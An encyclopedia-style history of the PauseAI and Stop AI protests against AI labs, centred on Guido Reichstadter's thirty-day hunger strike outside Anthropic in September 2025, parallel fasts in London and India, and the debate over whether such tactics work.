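# Protests, hunger strikes and blockades at Anthropic by activists who want AI development paused

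## Anthropic, the pause movement and the protests before September 2025

Since September 2025, activists have fasted, marched and blocked doors at the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. They demand a pause in training more powerful general AI systems, at least until someone can show that such systems are safe. Some want a permanent halt. Anthropic is an unusual target because its founders started it because they too worried about the dangers of powerful AI, and many people who share that worry consider it the most careful of the leading developers. Before September 2025, activists mostly protested at other companies, especially OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

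### Anthropic and its supporters

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021 after leaving over disagreements about safety and OpenAI's direction. Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research, became chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei became president. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's leaders say that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence and that the company's goal is to research how to make AI systems safe and reliable.

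Anthropic justifies building powerful AI, despite the danger, as a bet. It argues that the technology is coming whether or not any one company abstains, so it is better to have developers who take the danger seriously among the leaders than to leave the lead to others. It also argues that safety researchers need frontier models, meaning models at or near the most capable level in existence, because the faults that matter may not show up in weaker ones, and that a leading company can set practices that rivals and legislators copy.

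Anthropic's early conduct gave this some support. In the summer of 2022 it finished training the first Claude but held it back, citing the need for more safety testing and a wish not to set off a race. ChatGPT came out that November and Claude the following March. The delay presumably hurt the company, but it had no product on sale and no customers to lose, so the episode is weak evidence about what it would give up later. In 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, since changed, that set out the safeguards it requires as its models grow more capable.

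People worried about AI risk have funded Anthropic and worked there. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded research on AI risk, led its $124 million funding round in May 2021. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, moved to Anthropic in 2024. Much of the company's culture comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and from the overlapping rationalist community. People in both had been discussing AI catastrophe for years before ChatGPT.

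According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), the safety movement has traditionally worked from the inside, cooperating with labs, research centres and think tanks, and its members were wary of campaigning because they wanted to be taken seriously. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* similarly describes people who preferred technical research and "elite persuasion" to public activism. To someone with that outlook, a job at Anthropic was a way to reduce the risk, while protesting outside its offices would make people less willing to listen.

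### The argument for stopping

The activists use the same terms as the companies. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that equals or exceeds human ability across most intellectual work. OpenAI is openly trying to build it and has defined it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work and, more loosely, as systems generally smarter than humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain. AGI might lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, each better at doing so than the last.

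The activists' argument begins with admissions by the people who run the AI companies that they are trying to build AGI and that it might end in catastrophe. In a press release for a protest at OpenAI, Stop AI (2025), the more radical of the two main protest groups, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on a worst case of "lights out for all of us". Stop AI has also circulated a headline in which Dario Amodei puts the odds of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%.

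Some of this evidence is weaker than the activists present it. The same press release cites a 19% chance of extinction, from a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. That was the mean answer to one version of the question, for which the median was 10%. Other wordings gave a median of 5%, and the question covered permanent disempowerment of humanity as well as extinction. The press release also quotes Altman as predicting that AI will probably end the world but that there will be great companies in the meantime, a line that one of Stop AI's organisers has called a joke. Still, even 5 or 10% is a remarkably high estimate for researchers to give about their own field, and it is high enough to support the activists' argument.

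The activists expect superintelligence to follow quickly once AI can do AI research better than the best human researchers, which would make the danger worse by leaving little time to notice and correct a mistake. Michaël Trazzi, who organised a march on the AI companies in 2026, told reporters that he wanted a pause because an AI that automates AI research and improves itself could lead to human extinction, according to Futurism.

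No one knows how to make such a system safe, either. In a flyer, PauseAI, the larger of the two groups, described controlling AI as an unsolved research problem and noted that OpenAI's official plan was to have future AI systems solve it. Researchers call this the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. *Is pausing AI possible*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives six reasons for a global pause, the first of which is that time may run out before anyone solves this problem.

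PauseAI's members think the problem may have a solution, in which case training could resume. But Stop AI holds that no experiment could show that something smarter than people will stay safe forever, and that nobody should therefore build it. No technology could meet that standard, and Stop AI does not expect AI to. Its members think the danger is so great that the builders must bear the whole burden of proof.

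Activists who consider AI development dangerous argue that governments must stop it, because a company that halts alone loses ground to its rivals. A country that halts alone also loses ground. PauseAI (2024) accepts in its published proposal that neither can be expected to hold out for long while others continue, so it asks for an international treaty.

Some people who also take AI risk seriously object to a pause for two reasons. First, if training stops while computer chips go on improving, the end of the pause could bring a sudden jump in ability, which they call an overhang. Second, researchers may have to build stronger systems to learn how to make them safe, so a complete stop would leave the field to whoever ignored it. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* answers that the group would restrain progress in computing hardware too, and that a regulator could approve particular training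 runs. These replies are reasonable, but they make the pause a much bigger undertaking, because it would then require control over the chip industry and a regulator that can tell a safe training run from an unsafe one.

### PauseAI and Stop AI

The demand reached the wider public in March 2023 through an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Tallinn that works on large-scale risks. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about AI catastrophe since the early 2000s, wrote in TIME that he did not sign because the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

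Two months later Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. It has grown into a network of national chapters. PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, written for Fortune, that the Future of Life Institute is now PauseAI's largest funder.

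The treaty that PauseAI proposed in October 2024 would need the signature of every UN member state. It would create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to approve or refuse deployments and large training runs. The group suggests requiring approval from a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) upwards. Above a much higher threshold, set roughly at GPT-4, the treaty would ban training general systems without a guarantee of safety. A system would cross that threshold if it had more than 10¹² parameters, used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, or was likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. The ban would not cover narrow tools, such as software that looks for cancer in scans. To detect violations, the group would track chips, inspect data centres and reward whistleblowers, which it thinks is workable because the chip supply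 chain is so concentrated. Developers passed GPT-4 long ago, and the group's later wording refers instead to "the most powerful general AI systems".

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024, with more radical aims and a more confrontational style. Both had been involved in PauseAI, whose leaders would not allow illegal protest. Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician from Seattle, had been running a small campaign called No AGI. Reichstadter had left two teenage children in Miami to work against AI in Oakland. He had experience with civil disobedience, having climbed a Washington bridge in 2022 to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, described Stop AI as mostly a small group who had once shared a house in West Oakland. One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco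 for more than forty years.

Stop AI asks governments to ban AGI permanently. Companies would have to destroy every general-purpose model at GPT-4's level or above, and governments would disband any company devoted to making such models. The group also wants a ban on all AI-generated images, video, audio and text, and a federal agency whose members must already believe that controlling AGI is impossible.

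Stop AI's proposed limit on training computation looks like a mistake. The group would start with the same cap as PauseAI, 10²⁵ operations, but wants to lower it to 10¹² because it expects better algorithms to do more with less computing. A laptop can perform 10¹² operations in about a second. The proposal compares the figure with Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but Watson was rated in operations per second, and a training cap limits the total number of operations. Read literally, the cap would rule out practically every neural network in use, including the specialised tools that Stop AI hopes to spare.

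Stop AI gives two accounts of how protest could achieve its aims, and they don't fit together well. The first relies on mass participation and cites the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, whose research on campaigns against governments found a very high success rate once 3.5% of a population took part in peaceful protest. That would be about 12 million people in the United States. Toppling a ruler is different from changing technology policy, but Stop AI has still made 3.5% its target. It plans to reach that number through civil disobedience and ordinary protest, and expects it to be enough to stop AI development. Stop AI also says a small group could stop AGI "very easily" by repeatedly barricading the entrances of AI offices and data centres. It takes this approach from Just Stop Oil, the British climate group, which it credits with ending new oil and gas licences in the UK, though a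 change of government in 2024 probably had more to do with that.

### The protests up to August 2025

The first protests were small and legal. PauseAI's *About Us* page describes a demonstration at Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels in May 2023 as the group's first public action, but the group's list of protests includes two that began a few days earlier, at Google DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco.

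On 12 February 2024 PauseAI and Kirchner's No AGI protested together outside OpenAI's office. Dozens of people pleaded with employees leaving for the day to quit, according to VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*. They were protesting because OpenAI had deleted its ban on military uses of its models a month earlier, without announcing it, and was then reported to have taken on the Pentagon as a client. On its event page, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI / No AGI Protest @ OpenAI San Francisco*, PauseAI argued that a company that revises its ethical boundaries for convenience cannot be trusted. The two organisers already wanted different things. Elmore told VentureBeat that she wanted a global pause until AGI was safe. Kirchner opposed even safe AGI, arguing that people who no longer had to work would lose much of what gives their lives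 meaning.

PauseAI continued in this way, holding protests in thirteen countries in May 2024. Kirchner and Reichstadter turned to direct action. Stop AI lists three blockades for that autumn, all at OpenAI: the road outside its Third Street office on 12 September, and the entrance of its Florida Street office on 24 September and 21 October.

One of the organisers of the October sit-in set out its plan in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024). The protesters would block the gate, go to jail, and block it again on release, until a court held them in custody. At trial they would plead necessity, the defence that a person broke the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. The organiser hoped that if a jury accepted this defence, the protesters might be free to keep blocking AI offices and data centres. Climate activists had tried the same defence with mixed results.

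A necessity defence requires an imminent harm, and the group's case for one was shaky. The press release for the sit-in gave a probability above 99% that AGI would cause human extinction. The organiser defended the figure by arguing that machines need conditions that are lethal to people, that the components that survive and replicate will be those that secure such conditions, and that no control system can prevent this indefinitely. Even if correct, this argument concerns the very long run and gives no date, and the organiser thought the press release's talk of AGI within a year made no sense. The legal case therefore relied on harms that OpenAI was allegedly causing already, such as deepfakes and the use of people's writing without consent. One reader replied that only a fringe minority, even among people worried about AI, believed the 99% figure, and that the group would come across as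 cranks. The organiser broadly agreed with the criticism of the text.

The best-known blockade took place on 22 February 2025. Stop AI had advertised a "legal protest" in the name of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had accused the company of misusing copyrighted work and who died in November 2024. The group asserts on its event page that someone killed him, but San Francisco's medical examiner ruled the death a suicide. However, Stop AI had also announced that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting in front of the doors, according to FOX LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*.

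Reichstadter ran a steel chain through the handles of the front door and locked it. He, Kaufmyn and others then sat down in front. OpenAI called 911. Police told the protesters that they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. They refused, and the police cut the chain. The District Attorney's office wrote that officers cited the protesters, while FOX LA reported three arrests. Both may be right, since police in California often cite and release people they arrest for minor offences.

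It was a Saturday and KQED noted that the offices were closed, so the chain would have kept few people, if any, from working. The protest led to pictures, some news coverage and criminal charges, on which a jury later convicted Kaufmyn.

In June 2025 PauseAI held what it called its biggest protest yet, at Google DeepMind in London, over the company's failure to keep safety commitments when it released a new model. About sixty people came. Stop AI was due back outside OpenAI on 25 July for an ordinary two-hour demonstration after work.

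### Why OpenAI came first

OpenAI had given the protesters more grounds for complaint. It made the best-known AI product in the world, and it kept changing its commitments. Elmore's complaint in 2024 went beyond the Pentagon. Altman had boasted in June 2023 that OpenAI's board could fire him, but when the board tried that November, it could not enforce its decision. She asked what use policies were if they did not restrict the company. The Stop AI organiser who explained the October sit-in also objected to OpenAI's attempt to turn from a nonprofit into a business, which he called illegal, and to the departure of most of its safety researchers. A necessity defence was also easier to base on present misconduct than on a forecast.

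Anthropic offered much less of this, and some of those researchers had gone there. Even a commenter on the LessWrong post *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy* who defended the later hunger strike granted that Anthropic was the more safety-conscious company and that at first glance it made more sense to protest against the most reckless ones. But the extinction argument applies to other AI companies as well as OpenAI. Stop AI's proposal is directed at "the AI tech companies in San Francisco", where Anthropic's headquarters are about two miles from the doors that Reichstadter chained. By July 2025 the group was demanding the closure of every company building AGI.

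There is no known demonstration at Anthropic's headquarters from before September 2025. PauseAI's list of protests, which ends in February 2024, includes none, and Stop AI's blockades were all at OpenAI. The only hint of an earlier one is in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, a Wired report of November 2025, which mentions demonstrations "over the past couple of years" outside several companies, including Anthropic. The report doesn't date these demonstrations, and the sentence may refer only to the hunger strike.

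The closest thing to an earlier protest against Anthropic came in February 2025, when a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at Effective Altruism Global, a conference of the movement that had done much to shape Anthropic. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, was speaking. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that the protester called Shah a murderer and then insulted the audience.

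## The thirty-day hunger strike outside Anthropic, September 2025

On Monday 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters at 500 Howard Street, the first known protest there. Reichstadter, a Stop AI co-founder who had chained OpenAI's doors that February, set up a folding chair and a chalkboard and said he would stay until Dario Amodei, the chief executive, answered him. He went thirty days without food and stopped without getting an answer. During his strike, three other men began fasts of their own, two of them outside Google DeepMind in London.

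### Reichstadter's earlier protests

Reichstadter was 45 and had spent about twenty years in the jewellery business in Florida. He first learned about the risks of AGI around 2000, while studying mathematics and physics, according to SFGATE's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week*. He told UnHerd that the launch of ChatGPT made his fears more concrete. *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (Zhou, 2025), a report for The Epoch Times, states that he moved to San Francisco in 2022 to warn people about AI. UnHerd reports that he arrived in 2024, after he met Sam Kirchner through PauseAI. The later date is probably right, since PauseAI was founded in May 2023.

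He had gone on hunger strike before, in April 2022, outside the offices of Daniella Levine Cava, the mayor of Miami-Dade County, to demand that she declare a climate emergency. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* gives the length as 14 days, and Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) gives it as 15. The shorter figure matches the two weeks he mentioned to other reporters, and the extra day may be the one on which he ate again. He told Business Insider that he had felt able to carry on.

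His bridge protest in Washington later that year lasted 28 hours, according to Wilkins's Futurism article *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic's Headquarters*. He also chained himself to a security fence over the same abortion ruling. "Civil resistance works," he said in a video from the bridge. Sitting on a pavement without eating was milder than the bridge protest or the chain at OpenAI, and he could do it without inviting arrest. That may have mattered to him, because he was facing charges over the OpenAI protest. He told Business Insider that his trial would be in September, but he was still waiting for it when UnHerd profiled him the following February.

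It is unclear how far this was a Stop AI protest. Wilkins presented it as one, and Business Insider described Reichstadter as the group's founder. But UnHerd reports that he had left in August amid internal disputes. In an April 2026 post quoted by Goldman, Stop AI said he had been "removed" in 2025, without giving a month. Whether he left or was removed, he seems to have been out of the group, or on his way out, when he began his fast on Howard Street. He did not mention Stop AI in his public statement, but he was still sending people to its website two weeks into the fast, which suggests the dispute was not about its aims.

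### The first days on Howard Street

On the chalkboard he wrote "Hunger Strike Day 1, Anthropic: Stop the Race to General Intelligence!", and he changed the number as the days passed. Business Insider reported that he delivered a letter to Amodei's desk on the first day, while the San Francisco Standard reported that he gave it to the security guard in the lobby. The second account is more specific and more plausible, because a stranger is unlikely to get past the lobby. Nobody outside the company knows whether Amodei read the letter.

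Zhou dates the letter to 2 September, which may not be a real conflict. The first of September was Labor Day, when few people would have been at work, so Reichstadter may have set up that day and handed in the letter the next morning. SFGATE called Tuesday 9 September the eighth day of the protest, which also implies a count from the 2nd. The San Francisco Standard reports that he ate his last meal on the evening of 31 August, so the fast itself began on the 1st.

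On 3 September he published a statement on X, which also appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with the rationalist community. He wrote that AI was already doing serious harm, that experts were warning of far worse, including the destruction of life on Earth, and that the companies' race was approaching a point of no return. He called on Anthropic's management, directors and employees to stop their "reckless actions" immediately, repair the harm already done, do everything in their power to stop the race, and make sure the public understood the danger. He asked everyone else who understood the risk to speak up, and ended: "Let us act as if this emergency is real."

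On 27 August, as Zhou noted, Anthropic disclosed that criminals had used Claude for hacking and extortion, with 17 victims that included health care companies and emergency services. But Reichstadter was mainly concerned about systems that did not exist yet. He told Zhou that if a company released a model able to design biological weapons, somebody would find a way around the safeguards. He also told SFGATE about a slower route to disaster, in which AI gradually displaces people from governments and other institutions and takes up the resources they need to live. He thought an engineer in the building behind him might already have the idea for the decisive breakthrough, so he would not wait for clearer signs.

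Anthropic had recently raised about $13 billion, according to Wilkins in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, and investors valued it at $183 billion. SFGATE's reporter found Reichstadter sitting hunched in a rollator, a wheeled walking frame with a seat, drinking from a bottle of water that a construction worker in Anthropic's building had given him.

On Friday 12 September Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist, came to sit with Reichstadter and told the San Francisco Standard that she might begin a hunger strike too. She had been worried about AI for only about three months, since meeting him and others at a protest outside Travis Air Force Base against the Trump administration's immigration policies. Wynd Kaufmyn, who helped block OpenAI's doors in February, had met him at a protest about Palestine. He seems to have found much of his support among people who already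 protested regularly, and their worries were often broader than his. Thomas Sorgen, for example, mentioned jobs, privacy and the energy that data centres use.

### What he asked for

The San Francisco Standard listed three demands: that Anthropic stop endangering lives through AI development, that it use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and that Amodei explain why he believed he had the right to risk human lives.

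Other reporters described the third demand as a fallback. According to Zhou, Reichstadter had asked Amodei in the letter to stop developing the technology and do everything in his power to stop the race or, if he was unwilling, to meet Reichstadter "face-to-face as a human being" and justify himself. On day nine Reichstadter told Wilkins that he wanted Anthropic either to stop work or to give him an explanation. SFGATE also reported a choice between the two. This version makes more sense, since Amodei would have had little left to justify if he had agreed to stop.

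Reichstadter was demanding that one of the world's most valuable start-ups give up its main line of work, but he would apparently have started eating again if the company had talked to him. He told the San Francisco Standard that he would continue indefinitely until Amodei agreed to meet him, and Business Insider that he would remain until the company responded.

He also did not want to end all AI. Business Insider reported that he was asking Amodei to stop frontier development. He thought that "great things could be done with very limited systems". On that account, Anthropic could perhaps have kept selling some existing products. His written statement is harder to reconcile with this, because in it he also objected to harm that AI was already doing, and he never said which current systems he would accept.

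The San Francisco Standard reported that Reichstadter asked Anthropic to halt if other companies did the same, which is wrong, or at least misleading. That was the demand at DeepMind. Reichstadter attached no such condition in his statement, and in the other interviews he wanted Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals did, and then to work on stopping them.

Anthropic could have granted the meeting on its own, with almost no downside beyond setting a precedent. Reichstadter might not have learned much, since Amodei would presumably have repeated Anthropic's usual argument that others would build the technology anyway. But his request was more personal than a policy paper. "This company is building technology that their CEO acknowledges puts my life at risk," he told the San Francisco Standard, adding that it also endangered his children and everyone else. Amodei had signed a public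 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Anthropic could also have stopped frontier development on its own, since nobody was forcing it to continue. But it would have given up most of what investors had just paid for, while OpenAI, Google and others carried on. PauseAI accepts that a company cannot be expected to hold out for long in that position. Reichstadter's second demand was meant to address this problem, but no company can meet it in full. Anthropic could lobby for a treaty, fund the diplomacy and say publicly that it wanted to be stopped, but only governments could conclude the treaty. Reichstadter knew that, and told Zhou that he wanted an agreement between the world's superpowers to prohibit advanced AI.

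Anthropic could have met Reichstadter's request to warn the public without anyone's help, but his complaint on this point was weaker. He told Zhou that the company was failing in its duty to make sure society understood the risk, but in May 2025 Amodei had said that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and that its producers had a duty to be honest about what was coming. Few chief executives talk about their own product that way. Reichstadter could fairly reply that this warning was about jobs, not extinction, and that a company that really believed it was endangering everyone would say so more often and more forcefully.

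### The fasts in London and Bengaluru

On Friday 5 September, Michaël Trazzi began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's headquarters in Pancras Square, London. Trazzi, a 29-year-old Frenchman, had worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before it closed, and had since begun making films and short videos about AI. He would organise a march on the AI companies the following year. Reichstadter told Wilkins that they had not coordinated beforehand, but Trazzi was openly following his example and has said that he probably wouldn't have been there otherwise.

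Trazzi was also less alarmed by existing AI than Reichstadter was. In *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025), an essay Business Insider based on a conversation with him on the fourth day of his strike, he said he didn't believe current models could directly cause a catastrophe. He feared recursive self-improvement, and thought AI would more likely than not reach that stage before 2030.

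Trazzi's demand was much narrower. In his announcement, which Remmelt (2025) copied to LessWrong as *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*, he asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to state publicly that the company would halt development of frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so. Hassabis could have promised this conditional pause on his own, and DeepMind would have lost nothing to its rivals by keeping the promise, since they would have stopped too. Trazzi hoped that if enough leaders said the same thing in public, that would be the start of a coordinated halt.

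Both of Business Insider's pieces give a slightly different demand, in which Trazzi wants Hassabis to promise not to *release* another frontier model if the others agree. A ban on releases would do little about the danger that worried Trazzi most, because a company could still train models and use them internally, which is where he expected AI to start automating research. The written announcement is presumably the better guide to what he meant, and he later repeated its wording when he defended the strike online.

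Denys Sheremet, a student from Amsterdam, joined him about two days later with the same demand. Sheremet said he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted, so, unlike Reichstadter, he began with a limit in mind.

Trazzi lasted about a week. On Thursday 11 September he announced that he was stopping, after he had fainted and two doctors had advised him to end the fast. Sheremet went on alone, and that Saturday he and Reichstadter talked by video while a reporter from the San Francisco Standard listened. Reichstadter told him the story from Genesis in which Abraham bargains with God to spare Sodom if ten righteous people live there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said. (In Genesis there are not, and God destroys the city.)

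Sheremet ended his fast on 23 September after 16 days, according to ThePrint's *An IIT & Berkeley graduate is fasting to stop AI takeover*. The San Francisco Standard reports that he and Trazzi started together, but a 16-day fast ending on 23 September would have started on 7 September, and ThePrint also reports that he arrived after Trazzi had begun.

ThePrint wrote mainly about a fourth man, Samuel Shadrach, 24, who was fasting on a livestream from India. He wanted the United States and China to sign a treaty pausing AI research, which no company could grant. In *Day 8 hunger strike protest against superintelligent AI*, a post on LessWrong, he committed to fasting for at least 18 days and said he would not fast to death. He was willing to move his protest to an AI company's office if someone solved his visa problem and provided $20,000.

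| | Where | Dates in 2025 | Length | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guido Reichstadter | Anthropic, San Francisco | 1 September to 30 September or 1 October | 30 days | Stop frontier development, or meet him and justify it |
| Michaël Trazzi | Google DeepMind, London | 5 to 11 September | About 7 days | A conditional pause |
| Denys Sheremet | Google DeepMind, London | About 7 to 23 September | 16 days | A conditional pause |
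| Samuel Shadrach | Online, from India | From about 11–14 September | At least 13 days | A US–China treaty |

Trazzi reported more contact with staff than Reichstadter did. He wrote during the strike that employees of Google, DeepMind, Meta and Sony had expressed support in the street, and later that some DeepMind employees had supported the strike inside the company. He named none of them, and encouraging a striker outside the office is different from pressing management to change course. Hassabis did not make the promise.

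### How the strike ended

Reichstadter was still on Howard Street on day 16, when he gave a long interview, probably to Shadrach, who had interviewed him for his YouTube channel. *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstader interviewed* quotes him as saying that he couldn't live with himself if he let society "sleepwalk into disaster", and that he owed it to his children to do everything he could. He also said that many of the people he spoke to on the street already believed AI would kill everyone.

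Reichstadter's model was the 1963 civil rights campaign in Birmingham, Alabama. He said that 5,000 schoolchildren had gone to jail there, which changed how the country saw segregation and led directly to the Civil Rights Act. President Kennedy did propose the bill the month after the children marched. But the Birmingham campaign involved mass arrests, while Reichstadter was one man sitting legally on a pavement, so the comparison is better evidence of what he hoped to start than of what his fast could do by itself. When the interviewer asked why Eliezer Yudkowsky was not also on hunger strike, Reichstadter replied that people "can find many different reasons not to do things".

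There is less to report about his dealings with Anthropic's staff. The interviews describe the guard who took his letter and the construction worker who gave him water, neither of whom had any say over what the company built. He had addressed employees directly in his statement, and the remark about ten people of integrity suggests he was counting on some of them. As far as is known, none publicly supported him during the strike.

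He stopped after 30 days. The thirtieth day was Tuesday 30 September counting from 1 September, or Wednesday 1 October counting from the 2nd, as SFGATE had. On 4 October, Blockchain.News' *30-Day Hunger Strike Ends at Anthropic HQ* (2025) cited a report by the news site Decrypt that he would continue the fight with new tactics.

That was the reason he gave for abandoning his promise to stay until Amodei met him. It is hard to blame him, since an indefinite hunger strike against someone who does not respond can end only in retreat or serious injury, and Reichstadter had already gone twice as long as in Miami. His parting statement was angrier than his first one. In September he had mostly blamed the companies, but now he wrote that people with everything at stake could not stand by while a "malignant conspiracy" against the human race flourished under the protection of "corrupt and inept governments".

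The strike failed by the terms Reichstadter had set on Howard Street. Anthropic did not stop, and Amodei did not meet him or explain himself. But Reichstadter had also told the San Francisco Standard that he wanted to get the word out, and he did better at that. Three people in two other countries had followed his example, and reporters who had probably never heard of him in August had printed his case against the company. Some months later, he told UnHerd that his goal was "finding a viable coalition of individuals who are willing to push back", which did not depend on Amodei.

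He still favored blocking doors. On day nine of the fast, he asked Wilkins why people were sitting around when they could go and lock the companies' doors shut. In early December he was booked into San Francisco County Jail, accused of violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

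## The argument over hunger strikes and law-breaking, September 2025 to April 2026

People who shared Reichstadter's fears started arguing about his fast within days. Many agreed that AI could kill everyone but doubted that fasting outside an office would make this less likely. Activists had also argued about whether to break the law since Stop AI was founded. That argument became more serious in November 2025, when Sam Kirchner, the group's other founder, disappeared after allegedly threatening to kill people at OpenAI. In April 2026, a 20-year-old who had posted in both PauseAI's and Stop AI's online forums allegedly tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home.

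### The dispute over the fasts

Mikhail Samin, who runs a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, was one of the sharpest critics on LessWrong. He had talked to Reichstadter before the strike and wasn't convinced that Reichstadter had a theory of change, meaning an account of how the strike would achieve its goal. Samin thought Reichstadter was fasting because it seemed the right thing to do in an emergency, and called this "vibe-protesting". He thought hunger strikes could be powerful if the strikers had supporters, a just demand, a wise strategy and a target who would either give in or look like a villain. But he didn't expect an AI company to give in to a few outsiders, and he noted that the American media rarely cover hunger strikes widely.

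Samin was right about the demand, since Anthropic carried on as before, but he was probably too pessimistic about the coverage. Trazzi replied from London that Business Insider had already published two pieces and that he had given three more interviews in a day. Samin said he would change his mind somewhat if any of this went viral in the United States with a good message. The strikes got a fair amount of coverage, but probably not enough to meet that standard.

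Another critic had told Trazzi in person, before he began, that DeepMind should ignore him whether or not he was willing to die. If he was willing and did die, the critic argued, he would make the world worse, because he could do more good alive.

This seems correct as an objection to using these fasts as a threat. Sheremet had set a limit at the start, so nobody could mistake his fast for a threat to starve to death. Reichstadter set no limit, but he stopped after 30 days because his "body was beginning to shut down", as he later told Gazetteer SF for *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Many of the best-known hunger strikers, such as the British suffragettes, were prisoners, and their jailers would have had to answer for their deaths. Anthropic had no such responsibility for a man on the pavement and could wait.

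Trazzi answered that if he fasted, other people might too. Sheremet had then joined him, which supported his point. Another commenter objected that if the recruits were also unwilling to die, the threat would be just as empty, and if they were willing, Trazzi would have drawn them into more danger than he accepted himself. But this assumes that a fast has to work as a threat. If the aim is attention, several people fasting for a week may attract more of it than one, without any of them coming close to dying.

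The concern about safety was reasonable, though. Trazzi wrote during his fast that he thought it was relatively safe and that medics near King's Cross were willing to help in an emergency, but he later fainted.

Defenders said the strikes were meant to attract attention. They wanted the public and politicians to take the risk of extinction seriously, and thought almost any coverage short of open hostility would help. One suggested that the strikers needed only one chief executive to respond, because the others would then look villainous for staying silent. Neither Amodei nor Hassabis responded publicly while the men were fasting. Trazzi did report conversations with two sympathetic DeepMind employees, and said that David Silver, one of the company's most prominent researchers, had been vaguely sympathetic too.

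A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum was much harsher, calling Reichstadter's fast closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest. The commenter predicted that almost nobody would notice except effective altruists and rationalists who already agreed, because AI safety was not about to become a major public issue and Anthropic was not even the most famous company neglecting it. The commenter also feared that publicity would encourage imitators, and reported the post about the strike to the forum's moderators. Contrary to the prediction, general news outlets covered the strike. Three more men did fast, as the commenter had feared, though none is known to have suffered lasting harm.

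Samin also objected that a hunger strike shows the public that someone is very frightened, while he wanted people to learn that scientists think AI might kill everyone, and why. The coverage did not resolve this objection. Reporters asked Reichstadter for his reasons and printed some of them, but several headlines were about how many days he had gone without food.

Trazzi offered to look back on the argument at the end of the year, and one participant set an email reminder for 20 December. By then Kirchner was missing, Reichstadter had been to jail again, and the press was writing about whether Stop AI was dangerous.

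### Research on whether protest works

The forum critics mostly argued from intuition. Michael Dickens, who had reviewed the research on large non-violent protests, replied that many effective altruists were too quick to dismiss such tactics. He was about 90% confident that large non-violent protests were effective. But he thought hunger strikes were different enough that this evidence might not apply to them, and he was very uncertain whether they worked.

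The main difficulty in such research is that people tend to protest where opinion is already moving their way. Some researchers get round this by using the weather. Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013) studied the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative movement, held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain kept some people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics, so the researchers compared places where it rained with similar places that stayed dry. The dry places had larger rallies, and Republicans won more votes there in the 2010 elections, roughly seven to fourteen extra votes for each extra protester. This is a surprisingly large effect, though neighbouring counties usually get the same rain, so the study has fewer independent comparisons than it appears to.

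Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near non-violent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5%. Violent protests in 1968 probably moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9%.

Wasow's work also bears on Reichstadter's comparison between his fast and the Birmingham campaign of 1963. Wasow found that non-violent protest did most to change news coverage and opinion when the authorities or vigilantes responded with repression. But San Francisco's police had offered Stop AI somewhere to protest, and Anthropic let Reichstadter stay outside its office. That was better for the protesters but gave the public much less reason to take their side. The civil rights protests and the Tea Party rallies were also far larger than anything Stop AI had organised.

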